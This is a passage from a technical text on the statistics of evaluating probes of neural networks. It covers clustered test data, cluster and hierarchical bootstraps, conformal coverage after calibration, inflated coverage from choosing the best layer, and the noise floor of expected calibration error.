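| Correlation between hits | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3,020 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,589 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 816 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 549 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 368 |
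| 1 | 10.0 | 302 |

Assuming a correlation of 0.5 within clusters, the 3,020 answers carry about as much information as 550 independent ones. By the normal approximation, the smallest shortfall from 90% coverage that the test detects with 80% power is then 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if all the answers were independent. A nominal 5% test that ignores the clustering would wrongly reject a probe with exactly 90% coverage about 24% of the time.

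Sampling more answers to the same questions hardly helps. Twenty answers per question would raise the effective sample size from 549 to 575, and more answers could never raise it above $k/\rho$, which is 604. Spreading the original 3,020 answers over 604 questions, five to each, would raise it to 1,007. Telling 90% coverage from 88% takes 1,510 independent examples, or about 830 questions with ten answers each.

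A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme for repeated outputs of one model. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open models to judge the same answers ten times each. On the main part of their benchmark, the correlation between repeated verdicts was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Coverage hits may be correlated differently from verdicts, so an experimenter still has to measure $\rho$ for the probe being tested.

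Even tiny correlations within clusters matter when the clusters are very large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined accuracy differences between models on 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For one pair of models, a correlation of 0.0002 gave a design effect of 1.19, because each subject had about 860 questions. A test on one long sequence is the extreme case, since all its tokens belong to a single cluster. According to a formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), matching $n_0$ independent cases takes $n_0(1-\rho)/(1-n_0\rho)$ cases from a single cluster. At a correlation of 0.1, matching five independent cases takes nine tokens, matching nine takes 81, and matching ten is impossible.

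### Estimating the correlation from the hits

If every cluster has $m$ cases, the experimenter can compute the share of hits in each one and compare the variance of these shares with $\hat C(1-\hat C)/m$, the variance that independent hits would produce. The ratio estimates the design effect, and

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\text{ratio}-1}{m-1}.$$

With ten answers per question and 90% observed coverage, independent hits would give a variance of 0.009 in per-question coverage. If the observed variance is 0.0495, the ratio is 5.5 and the estimated correlation between hits on the same question is 0.5.

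Such a correlation is easy to see in the raw counts. Suppose each question has its own hit rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. The correlation is then $1/(a+b+1)$, which *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses for repeated answers to the same problem. A mean hit rate of 90% and a correlation of 0.5 correspond to Beta(0.9, 0.1). Under that distribution, all ten intervals contain the latent for 74% of questions, compared with 35% if hits were independent.

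A clustered standard error avoids estimating $\rho$ altogether. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language model tests with related questions. In the notation used here,

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in c}(H_i-\hat C)\Bigr)^2.$$

The clustered formula adds up the misses in each cluster before squaring the total, so misses that fall in the same cluster increase the standard error. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for accuracy scores. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, 1.88 times on MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2.

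Readers can make these calculations only if a study publishes its hits by cluster. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt but counted prompts rather than responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response.

### The cluster bootstrap

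A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data at hand. The ordinary version draws single cases, which breaks up the clusters and makes the interval too narrow. The cluster bootstrap draws whole questions or sequences:

1. From the $k$ clusters, draw $k$ with replacement. Some will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Keep every case in each cluster drawn. A cluster drawn twice enters as two separate clusters.
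3. Compute observed coverage on the new sample.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranked language models using 1,200 comparisons, six from each of 200 contexts. Resampling whole contexts in the bootstrap, instead of single comparisons, widened the intervals by only 11% to 27% and left the ranking unchanged. For observed coverage, which is an average, the clustered standard error gives about the same answer as this bootstrap with less computation. Researchers use the bootstrap for measures without a simple standard-error formula, such as ECE, although simulations have measured problems with it there too.

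The right unit to draw depends on where the probe will be used. If it will be used on new texts, the experimenter should draw whole texts and keep each one entirely in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe can learn peculiarities of a text that inflate its score on that text's remaining tokens. If the probe will be used only on further tokens from the same texts, variation between texts is not a source of error.

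### Too few clusters

With 20 sequences, the cluster bootstrap has only 20 independent cases to draw from, however many tokens they contain. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) simulated this problem for a classifier that is right 90% of the time, with a correlation of about 0.1 within each person's texts. The arithmetic is the same for a probe with 90% coverage. With about 30 texts per person, the coverage of the cluster bootstrap's nominal 95% interval never reached 95%, and it fell below 90% with fewer than 20 people.

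Two alternatives did better. The first, a hierarchical bootstrap, resamples people and then resamples each person's texts. With one invented success and one invented failure added as an extra person, its intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time at 20 people, against 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap with the same addition. Its intervals were too wide when people had only about three texts each. The second alternative multiplies the effective sample size by $(z/t)^2$ and puts the result into a standard interval formula such as Wilson's. Here $t$ is the critical value of Student's t distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom for $k$ clusters. At 20 clusters, the factor is 0.88. Both Wilson's interval and a closely related one were approximately accurate with this adjustment.

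Other papers also report excess false rejections or low coverage when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, and false rejection rates of 8% to 12% for nominal 5% tests with 11 to 20 clusters. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026), a bootstrap with 40 clusters produced sets of intervals with joint coverage of 90.6% to 93.5%, below the 95% target. A stricter method based on the t distribution achieved 96.4% to 97.6%. For hypothesis tests, a common remedy is the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster and randomly flips the signs of its residuals. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (2026), which had 22 clusters, this method raised a p-value from 0.0002 to 0.0018.

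The cluster bootstrap is less reliable when misses are rare. If all the misses of a probe's 99% intervals fall in two of 20 sequences, about 12% of cluster bootstrap samples will contain no misses, and the interval for coverage will extend to 100%. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had a similar problem with 20 items and a rare outcome. One p-value was 0.025 by the standard formula and 0.18 by the bootstrap, because a few bootstrap samples contained almost no variation in the outcome.

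Miller considers the normal approximation adequate for large tests. This is compatible with the results of Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), who simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and found that both clustered standard errors and the ordinary bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow. Among the methods they tried on clustered data, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every size. They had generated the data from the model that this method assumes, which favours it, but it generally did no worse than the normal approximation when they changed the distribution of true success rates. The 588 passages in DROP are enough for a clustered standard error, and 302 questions probably are too, but 20 long texts are not.

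### The fitted probe and the recipe

All of these methods hold the probe fixed. They measure how precisely a test has estimated the coverage of one trained probe, which is what someone about to use that probe needs to know. A paper that recommends a way to train probes makes a broader claim, that the same procedure would produce good intervals with new training data, another random seed or another network. Each repetition would produce a probe with its own coverage.

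Suppose the coverage of fitted probes varies with standard deviation $\sigma_N$ between networks, $\sigma_D$ between training sets for the same network, and $\sigma_S$ between seeds for the same training set. With $N$ networks, $D$ training sets for each and $S$ seeds for each training set, average coverage has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_N^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_D^2}{ND}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{NDS}$$

plus the error from the finite test set. If the three standard deviations are 3, 2 and 1 percentage points (invented figures), a single probe leaves a standard error of 3.7 points. Training 20 seeds on the same data reduces it only to 3.6, while five networks with one probe each reduce it to 1.7. For a linear probe fitted by an exact formula, new seeds change nothing at all.

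Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, had this problem when selecting attention heads, which are components of a transformer, instead of training probes. With fixed inputs, they selected the same heads for every seed, but they point out that this does not show the selection would be stable on new prompts. When the order of the symbols in the prompts was random, the selections differed. The two least similar selections contained nine different heads between them, five of which were in both.

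To measure how much coverage varies between trained probes, an experimenter can train several probes on separate training sets and subtract the variance due to test error from the variance of their observed coverages. For example, if 20 probes are each tested on a separate set of 500 examples, their coverages might have a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If test error alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the probes themselves vary by about 3.0 points. Variation between networks is harder to isolate. Sarfati and colleagues' probes had ECEs of 0.044, 0.054 and 0.102 on three networks, but the type of probe and the layer also differed. Networks tested on the same questions may also make correlated errors. *When More Sampling Hurts* cites an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judge models, which means the nine provide about as much information as two independent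 models.

A method can have good average coverage even if some of the probes it produces are very bad. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example for full conformal prediction, which uses the same data for training and calibration. At a nominal level of 90% and with a large training set, the method meets its coverage guarantee on average, but for nearly 10% of training sets its intervals never contain the true value.

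### Conformal coverage after calibration

With a separate calibration set, the coverage of the finished probe follows a beta distribution. For 100 calibration examples, the cutoff for a nominal 90% interval is the 91st smallest error, and coverage is the share of all future errors below it. Converting each error to its percentile among all possible errors turns the 100 calibration errors into independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1. Coverage is the 91st smallest of these numbers, which follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution. For 1,000 calibration examples, the distribution is Beta(901, 100).

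| Calibration examples | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of probes | Chance that coverage is below 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 83.6–95.1% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 88.1–91.8% | 2% |

More test examples cannot reduce this variation. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, notes that test hits are dependent even when the examples are independent, because every interval uses the same calibration errors. Over repeated calibrations, the correlation between two hits is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration examples. By the design effect formula, with 100 calibration examples, 1,000 test examples are only as informative about the recipe as 93 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be as informative as 102. The standard deviation of observed coverage falls from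 4.2 points with 100 test examples to 3.1 with 1,000, and levels off at 3.0. A large test does measure the coverage of the finished probe, but if that coverage is 86%, only recalibration can raise it.

More calibration examples reduce the variation. Marques calculates that 128 are enough for a 90% interval's coverage to be within 5 percentage points of 90% with 95% probability, but that being within 1 point takes 3,448. An experimenter who cannot get more examples can choose a stricter cutoff, as Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest. With 100 examples, using the 96th smallest error as the cutoff instead of the 91st limits the chance of coverage below 90% to about 2%, but the intervals are wider and cover 95% on average.

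The beta distribution also requires independent calibration examples. If 1,000 examples consist of ten tokens from each of 100 texts, with a correlation of 0.5 within each text, they are equivalent to about 182 independent examples, and the standard deviation of coverage is roughly 2.2 percentage points instead of 0.9.

Reshuffling the same data does not reveal this problem. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends splitting the labelled examples at random many times, recalibrating on each split and averaging the observed coverages. This is a good way to find programming mistakes. But with 100 calibration examples and no tied errors, the average over all possible splits is exactly 91/101 whatever the data, so it cannot show how much coverage would vary on new texts.

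## Calculating how the choice of the best layer inflates apparent coverage

The calculations so far concern a single probe chosen in advance. In a layer search, the experimenter trains a probe at every layer, and perhaps at several token positions, scores them all on the same held-out examples and reports one. Each combination of layer, position and probe type is a candidate. With many candidates, some sound probes will fail by chance and some faulty ones will pass. The probe figures below are calculated, assuming independent candidates unless stated otherwise, although the layers of a real network are not independent.

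### False alarms and false passes

Suppose $K$ candidates all have exactly the nominal coverage, and each has probability $\alpha$ of failing its test by chance. The probability that at least one fails is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^K.$$

At $\alpha$ = 5%, the family-wise error rate, which is the chance that at least one sound candidate fails the test, is 40% for 10 candidates, 81% for 32 and 92% for 50. If all 50 layers are sound, a researcher who treats one failure as proof of overconfidence will usually find overconfidence where there is none.

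Now suppose the 50 candidates all cover 85% of cases at a nominal level of 90%. With 200 examples, a probe fails the exact one-sided test if it misses 28 or more. Each candidate has a 32% chance of missing 27 or fewer, so about 16 of the 50 faulty probes will pass, and the chance that none passes is negligible. The researcher can then report that one of these is well calibrated.

Protecting against false alarms makes false passes more common. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a probe then fails only if it has 35 or more misses, and a candidate with 85% coverage passes 81% of the time instead of 32%. The correction is appropriate for showing that some layer is overconfident, but it doesn't help show that the selected layer is sound, which is what researchers want to show in most probe studies.

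### The best of fifty faulty candidates

A false pass can happen even without a formal test, because the selected candidate's observed coverage is too high. Suppose each candidate has true coverage $C$. As in the sample-size formula, its observed coverage on $n$ examples is roughly normal with mean $C$ and standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{C(1-C)/n}$.

If the researcher picks the highest of $K$ independent scores, the expected score of the winner is $C + \kappa_K\sigma$, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal variables. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for the expected value at any rank, which that page expresses in terms of the normal density $\phi$ and cumulative distribution $\Phi$. For the largest value it becomes

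$$\kappa_K = K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx.$$

The integral has no simple closed form for large $K$, but good approximations exist. A polynomial in $\log K$ from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.249 for 50 candidates. The formula $(0.2069\ln\ln K+0.942)^4$, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), gives 2.246. The textbook approximation $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ gives 2.80, which is much too high at this size.

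With $C$ = 85% and $n$ = 200, $\sigma$ is 2.52 percentage points. The best of 50 candidates is expected to score 2.25 standard deviations above the truth, so it shows

$$85\% + 2.25 \times 2.52\% \approx 90.7\%.$$

On fresh data, the reported probe's coverage would average 85%, which is 5.7 points below its apparent coverage. This difference is the selection inflation. It makes the probe appear to meet its 90% target even though every candidate misses 15% of the time.

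Exact binomials change this only a little. The winner's expected score is 90.4%, slightly below the normal figure because observed coverage has a longer tail on the low side. A single candidate reaches 90% with probability 2.5%, so the chance that at least one of 50 does so is $1-0.9745^{50}$, or 72%. The same calculation for other searches, always with a true coverage of 85%, gives:

| Candidates | Examples | Winner's expected score, normal | Winner's expected score, exact | Chance that the best reaches 90% |
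|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 88.9% | 88.8% | 23% |
| 32 | 200 | 90.2% | 90.0% | 56% |
| 50 | 200 | 90.7% | 90.4% | 72% |
| 320 | 200 | 92.3% | 91.8% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 50 | 96.4% | 95.1% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 100 | 93.0% | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 500 | 88.6% | 88.5% | 3% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 87.5% | 87.5% | below 0.1% |

With 32 layers, as in Llama-2-7B, and 200 examples, the winner's expected score is exactly the nominal 90%.

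Sample size matters more than the number of candidates. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove that for models scored on one shared validation set, the inflation of the average score shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, while an upper bound on it grows only as $\sqrt{\log K}$. Quadrupling the number of examples therefore halves the inflation. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 320 slightly less than doubles it.

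Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, did the same calculation for accuracy, counting correct answers instead of hits. A classifier that guesses 20 coin flips has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 such classifiers does so is 18%. Large test sets reduce the problem but don't remove it. If 1,000 classifiers all have a true accuracy of 90%, the best is expected to score 92.9% on 1,000 test cases, 91.7% on 3,000 and 91.0% on 10,000.

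$K$ has to include every candidate that the researcher scored on the data, even those later discarded. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect of reusing the same examples in every round of a search. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the loop kept a version if it scored better than the current one. By the end, accuracy on the examples used to choose between versions exceeded accuracy on held-out examples by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 examples for selection, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. A researcher who revises a probe after each look at its coverage is running the same kind of loop, although the inflation in coverage need not be the same size.

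### Reading a winning score

If 50 independent layers all had true coverage at the nominal level, the best would be expected to show 94.5%. A best result of 90.4%, which only just meets the nominal level, is therefore evidence that the layers as a group fall short of it.

If the best of 50 layers shows about 90% coverage, all 50 may have a true coverage of 85%, with test error raising the best score. Alternatively, one layer may truly have 90% coverage while the other 49 have far less. The best score is then hardly inflated, because the other layers' coverage is too low for them to be selected. In the first case, the other 49 scores spread around 85% by roughly the amount that test error predicts, while in the second they sit far below the best score. Readers therefore need the observed coverage of every layer, not just the best, to tell the two cases apart.

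### Correlated layers

Candidates in a layer search share their test examples, and neighbouring layers have similar activations. If a coin record contains an unlucky run of heads, probes at most layers will overestimate the bias, and their intervals will miss the true value together. Such shared luck raises or lowers every score at once, so it doesn't affect which layer scores best.

To calculate what remains, assume that any two candidates' scores have the same correlation $r$. The error of candidate $k$ then splits into a shared part and a part of its own, a standard decomposition that *Estimating minimum effect with outlier selection* (2018) uses for correlated tests:

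$$e_k = \sigma\left(\sqrt{r}\,W + \sqrt{1-r}\,\zeta_k\right),$$

where $W$ and all the $\zeta_k$ are independent standard normal variables. The winner is the candidate with the largest $\zeta_k$. Since $W$ averages zero, the selection inflation is

$$\kappa_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-r}.$$

For 50 candidates with 85% coverage and 200 examples, this gives:

| Correlation | Winner's expected score | Chance that the best reaches 90% | Independent candidates with the same inflation |
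|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.7% | 72% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 32% | about 11 |
| 0.8 | 87.5% | 15% | about 4 |
| 0.95 | 86.3% | 7% | fewer than 2 |

When Møllersen and Holsbø gave their 1,000 simulated classifiers a pairwise correlation of 0.36, the best one's expected excess over 90% fell from 1.73 points to 1.40, close to the 1.38 that the formula predicts.

Correlation between candidates lowers the average inflation but makes the result of a single search less predictable. At $r$ = 0.8, the winner's score has a standard deviation of 2.3 points, twice the figure for independent candidates, because the chance error that candidates share no longer averages out. At least one of the 50 faulty candidates still passes the formal test about 72% of the time, compared with 32% for a single candidate. Correlation also reduces the chance of at least one false alarm among 50 sound candidates, each tested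 at 5%, from 92% to about 24%.

An experimenter can estimate the inflation without assuming a value for $r$. Hu and Tang obtain the noise that matters for selection from the variance of the difference between two candidates on each test item. For candidates with equal coverage, that variance is simply the share $d$ of examples on which one interval hits and the other misses. The inflation is then

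$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}.$$

If pairs of layers disagree on an average of 5.1% of 200 examples, choosing the best of 50 layers inflates apparent coverage by 2.5 points. This is the $r$ = 0.8 case in the table.

Whether real layers are that similar has to be measured. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 separately built image classifiers on the ImageNet benchmark. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. At the models' average accuracy, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' errors. Probes that read the same network should often be more alike than that, though probes on layers at opposite ends of the network may be less alike.

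Equal correlation is the most doubtful assumption here. Suppose instead that adjacent layers have a correlation of 0.8, layers two apart 0.64, layers three apart 0.51, and so on. The average correlation over all pairs of 50 layers is then 0.15. Every fourth layer gives 13 candidates with correlations of at most 0.41. Choosing the best of those 13 alone would inflate its apparent coverage by at least 3.2 points, more than the 2.5 points that an equal correlation of 0.8 gives for all 50. An experimenter who measures the correlation only between adjacent layers and assumes it applies to every pair will therefore underestimate the inflation.

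### The effective number of candidates

Counting layers overstates the size of a search when the layers are correlated, as the last column of the table shows. Fifty layers with a correlation of 0.8 inflate the best layer's apparent coverage only as much as four independent layers would. This effective number of layers depends on the question, so it has to be recalculated for each one.

*Fractal Characterizations of MAX Statistical Distribution in Genetic Association Studies* (2009) defines the effective number as the $m$, not necessarily whole, for which $1-(1-p)^m$ equals the true probability that the largest of the correlated statistics crosses a threshold, where $p$ is the probability that a single one does. In the example with $r$ = 0.8, one candidate reaches 90% with probability 2.5% and the best of 50 does with probability 15%, so the effective number is about 6. Geneticists also use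 formulas based on the correlation matrix alone. One reviewed in *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled by methods based on the effective number of independent tests?* (2016) gives $1+K(1-r)$ for equally correlated tests, which is 11 here. The effective number for the same 50 layers is therefore 4, 6 or 11, depending on the method. For a coverage study, the calculation from disagreements is safer because it estimates the inflation directly.

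### When one layer is truly better

Real layers differ in quality, which reduces the inflation. De la Pena and colleagues prove that, for given noise, the expected score of the top-scoring candidate exceeds the best true score by the most when all candidates are equally good. The same limit applies to the expected gap between the selected layer's score and its own true coverage, because the noise in that layer's score cannot exceed the largest noise value among all the layers.

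Suppose one layer has 90% coverage and the other 49 have 85%, again with 200 examples. By exact calculation, the best observed coverage averages 91.1%. The 90% layer is selected about 44% of the time, so the selected layer's true coverage averages 87.2%, and the inflation is 3.9 points instead of 5.4. With 1,000 examples, the 90% layer is selected about 99% of the time, and the inflation is below 0.1 points.

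In this example, the winning score is 1.1 points above the true coverage of the best layer and 3.9 points above that of the selected layer. The 2.8-point difference is the loss from choosing the wrong layer. The two gaps are easy to confuse, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that the literature has used the term "winner's curse" for both. The smaller gap may matter to someone who wants to know whether the network contains a well-calibrated layer, but anyone who plans to use the selected probe needs the larger one.

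A better layer can also score below the best of many weaker ones. Møllersen and Holsbø considered a new classifier whose true accuracy is at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for one of the old classifiers. They found that the new classifier has only a 10% chance of beating the expected best score of 1,000 old ones.

Only candidates close to the top contribute much to the inflation. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) counts a candidate as a competitor if its true score is within twice an error radius of the best. This radius is never smaller than that of an ordinary confidence interval for one candidate, which is about 5 points with 200 examples and 85% coverage. A layer is therefore excluded only if it is at least about 10 points worse than the best. A run of similar middle layers will all remain competitors, but early layers that carry no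 information about the latent may well be excluded if their intervals are far too narrow.

### Rules for selecting a layer

Few researchers would choose a layer by the highest coverage alone, because that favours wide intervals. Other rules can bias reported coverage almost as much. The next table applies several rules to 50 independent candidates with 85% coverage and 200 examples:

| Selection rule | Expected coverage that the researcher reports | Source of the bias |
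|---|---|---|
| Highest observed coverage | 90.4% | direct |
| Largest p-value in a one-sided test | 90.4% | direct |
| Observed coverage closest to 90% | 89.8% | direct |
| Lowest mean squared error, fixed interval width | 89.6% | correlation with coverage |
| Narrowest interval among candidates that pass | 87.8% | direct, through the requirement to pass |
| Any rule applied to separate data | 85.0% | none |

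Choosing the candidate whose coverage is closest to nominal makes calibration look good whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide, even though the rule penalizes both errors. With 50 candidates, the selected one's measured coverage is within a single example of exactly 90% about 82% of the time, although none of the 50 has true coverage above 85%. If all the candidates had true coverage of 95%, the same rule would push the reported figure down toward 90%.

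In a one-sided test of candidates with equal sample sizes, choosing the layer with the highest p-value is the same as choosing the one with the highest coverage, because more hits always mean a larger p-value. In a two-sided test, it selects a candidate with coverage close to the nominal level. When sample sizes differ, it also favours candidates with fewer examples, because a small test has less power to produce a low p-value. Even if all 50 candidates were sound, the largest of 50 independent p-values would average about 0.98, so a high p-value is weak evidence about the selected layer.

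For yes-or-no latents, a researcher may choose the layer whose probe has the lowest ECE. This biases the reported ECE downward, while finite samples bias it upward, so the net error can be in either direction. The choice biases the coverage of the same probe's intervals or label sets only to the extent that candidates with low ECE by chance also tend to have high coverage by chance.

#### Selection by accuracy

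Selecting the most accurate layer and then reporting its coverage can still inflate the coverage, unless the chance errors in a candidate's measured accuracy and coverage are uncorrelated. If their correlation is $s$ and both are roughly normal, the inflation is $s\,\kappa_K\,\sigma$.

Accuracy and coverage are closely related for many probes. If a probe has normal errors and intervals of fixed width, a small error on an example lowers the mean squared error and makes a hit more likely. At 85% coverage, the correlation between squared error and misses is 0.81, so choosing the layer with the lowest mean squared error inflates coverage by 0.81 × 5.7 = 4.6 points. The correlation can be weaker if the probe adjusts its interval widths to the difficulty of each example, or if accuracy means the share of correct labels.

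Choosing the most accurate layer can inflate apparent coverage even when another layer has better coverage, because the coverage of any layer that ranks in the top few is inflated too. The most accurate layer seldom has the best coverage. According to simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the best of 50 candidates on one measure has an even chance of being the best on another only when the two have a correlation of about 0.89.

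#### Selection by width

Requiring a pass and then choosing the narrowest interval introduces two errors. The first is that passing selects for high measured coverage, so the passing candidates in the example average 87.8%, even if width is unrelated to which ones pass. The second is that when widths differ for reasons unrelated to accuracy, the narrowest intervals are most likely to have low true coverage. The selected probe is then worse than average, and its reported coverage is too high.

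With conformal intervals, the second error doesn't show up in the reported coverage. Calibration sets each candidate's interval width so that about 90% of the calibration examples fall inside, so every candidate has the same coverage on those examples. The candidate with the narrowest intervals has them partly because its calibration errors happened to be small. Suppose 50 candidates have the same error distribution and independent errors on 200 calibration examples. Their true coverages average 90% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If the probe with the narrowest intervals is selected, its true coverage is the lowest of the 50, at about 85%, but its reported coverage is still 90%.

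Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, measured this loss of coverage on protein data. From 400 models, they chose the one with the narrowest prediction intervals, using the same 500 examples that set the interval widths. Coverage on new cases was 88.1%, with a standard error of 0.4 points, against a nominal 90%. A theorem they cite guarantees coverage of at least 80.5% for a search of this size, so the loss was far below the worst case, probably in part because the 400 models were variants of one method. Coverage fell considerably further in their simulations, which used 100 calibration examples and models built on random subsets of the inputs.

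Choosing the narrowest interval separately for each example is even riskier. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, construct a case in which one of $K$ methods, chosen at random for each example, returns an empty set and the others return every possible value. With ten methods, each has 90% coverage, but the smallest set is always empty and so never contains the answer. No sensible group of probes behaves this way, but the example shows that a 90% guarantee for every layer does not, by itself, guarantee any coverage for the narrowest interval at each token.

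Researchers may also choose the nominal level after seeing the data. For example, a researcher who finds the 95% intervals uselessly wide may switch to 80% intervals. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023) show in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* that the usual coverage guarantee no longer holds after such a switch, because it requires a level fixed without reference to the data.

### Choosing layers and choosing latents

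A study with several latents can select twice, once when it picks a layer for each latent and again when it decides which latents to report. Take 10 latents and 32 layers, with 85% coverage for all 320 probes, 200 examples each and independent hits:

| What the researcher reports | Expected observed coverage |
|---|---|
| One layer fixed in advance, all ten latents | 85.0% |
| One common layer with the best average, all ten latents | 86.7% |
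| The best layer for each latent, all ten latents | 90.0% |
| The best layer for each latent, the three best latents only | about 91.2% |
| The single best combination of layer and latent | 91.8% |

Reporting all ten latents doesn't reduce the inflation from choosing their layers separately. The ten figures are each too high by 5 points on average, so their mean is too, and its small standard error makes the inflated value look precise. Using one layer for all ten reduces the inflation because chance errors on different latents tend to cancel. They cancel less if the same texts supply all the latents and the hits are correlated. The common layer may also be a poor one for some latents, since the network may represent different latents at different depths.

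Selecting layers and leaving out latents also need different remedies. The layer choice is part of the method, because anyone who uses the probes will use the selected layers, so a test on fresh examples gives an unbiased estimate of coverage. Leaving out latents changes the claim. Fresh examples would correct the coverage estimate for the three reported latents, but they would not measure coverage for the seven that the researcher dropped. If those seven were truly worse, the claim that "probes recover calibrated intervals for the latents in this network" would remain false however large the new test was.

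## Simulation studies of bootstrap intervals for calibration error

Coverage is a proportion, so its sampling error is easy to calculate. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual score for probes of yes-or-no latents, is harder to analyze because sampling noise biases it upward, even when nobody has searched for a good layer. Researchers often put bootstrap intervals around ECE, but in simulations these intervals are least reliable for the well-calibrated probes that researchers most want to report.

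### The percentile bootstrap

The percentile bootstrap produces an interval for almost any metric. For independent cases, it works like the cluster bootstrap described earlier but resamples single cases. Each resample draws $n$ cases with replacement from the $n$ test cases, keeping each case's stated probability and outcome together. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the metric over a few thousand resamples form a 95% interval.

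The percentile bootstrap works reasonably well for observed coverage. If 86 of 100 intervals contain the latent, the number of hits in a resample follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 86, so resampling spreads the results around the observed value without shifting them. The percentile interval runs from 79% to 92%, close to the Wilson interval calculated earlier. The method fails at the extremes. If all 50 of 50 intervals contain the latent, every resample also has 50 hits, and the bootstrap interval has zero width, like the Wald interval.

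ECE behaves like a proportion at its extreme, because it cannot be negative and is exactly zero for a perfectly calibrated probe. It also adds up the sizes of the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a chance excess of "yes" in one bin doesn't cancel a chance shortage in another.

### The noise floor of ECE

Suppose a perfectly calibrated probe gives probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test has 200 examples in 10 bins of equal width, or about 20 per bin. For case $i$, let $u_i = y_i - p_i$ be the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") minus the stated probability. Because the probe is calibrated, $u_i$ averages zero and has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. The gap in bin $k$ is the average of $n_k$ such differences, so its variance is $v_k/n_k$, where $v_k$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ in that bin. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ has an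 average absolute value of $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8s$. The expected ECE is therefore

$$E[\text{ECE}] \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\sqrt{\frac{2v_k}{\pi n_k}}.$$

The expected gap is 0.039 in the two outermost bins, where $v_k$ is 0.047, and 0.089 in the two middle bins, where $v_k$ is 0.247. The average gap over all ten bins is about 0.07, so a probe with no calibration error will typically have a measured ECE of about 0.07 on this test, with a standard deviation of about 0.017.

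The same formula gives the noise floor for other designs:

| Examples | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.086 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

The floor is roughly $0.31\sqrt{K/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many examples or a quarter of the bins. It is lower for a probe whose probabilities are mostly near 0 or 1, since those outcomes vary less. Two probes tested on the same examples can therefore have different floors.

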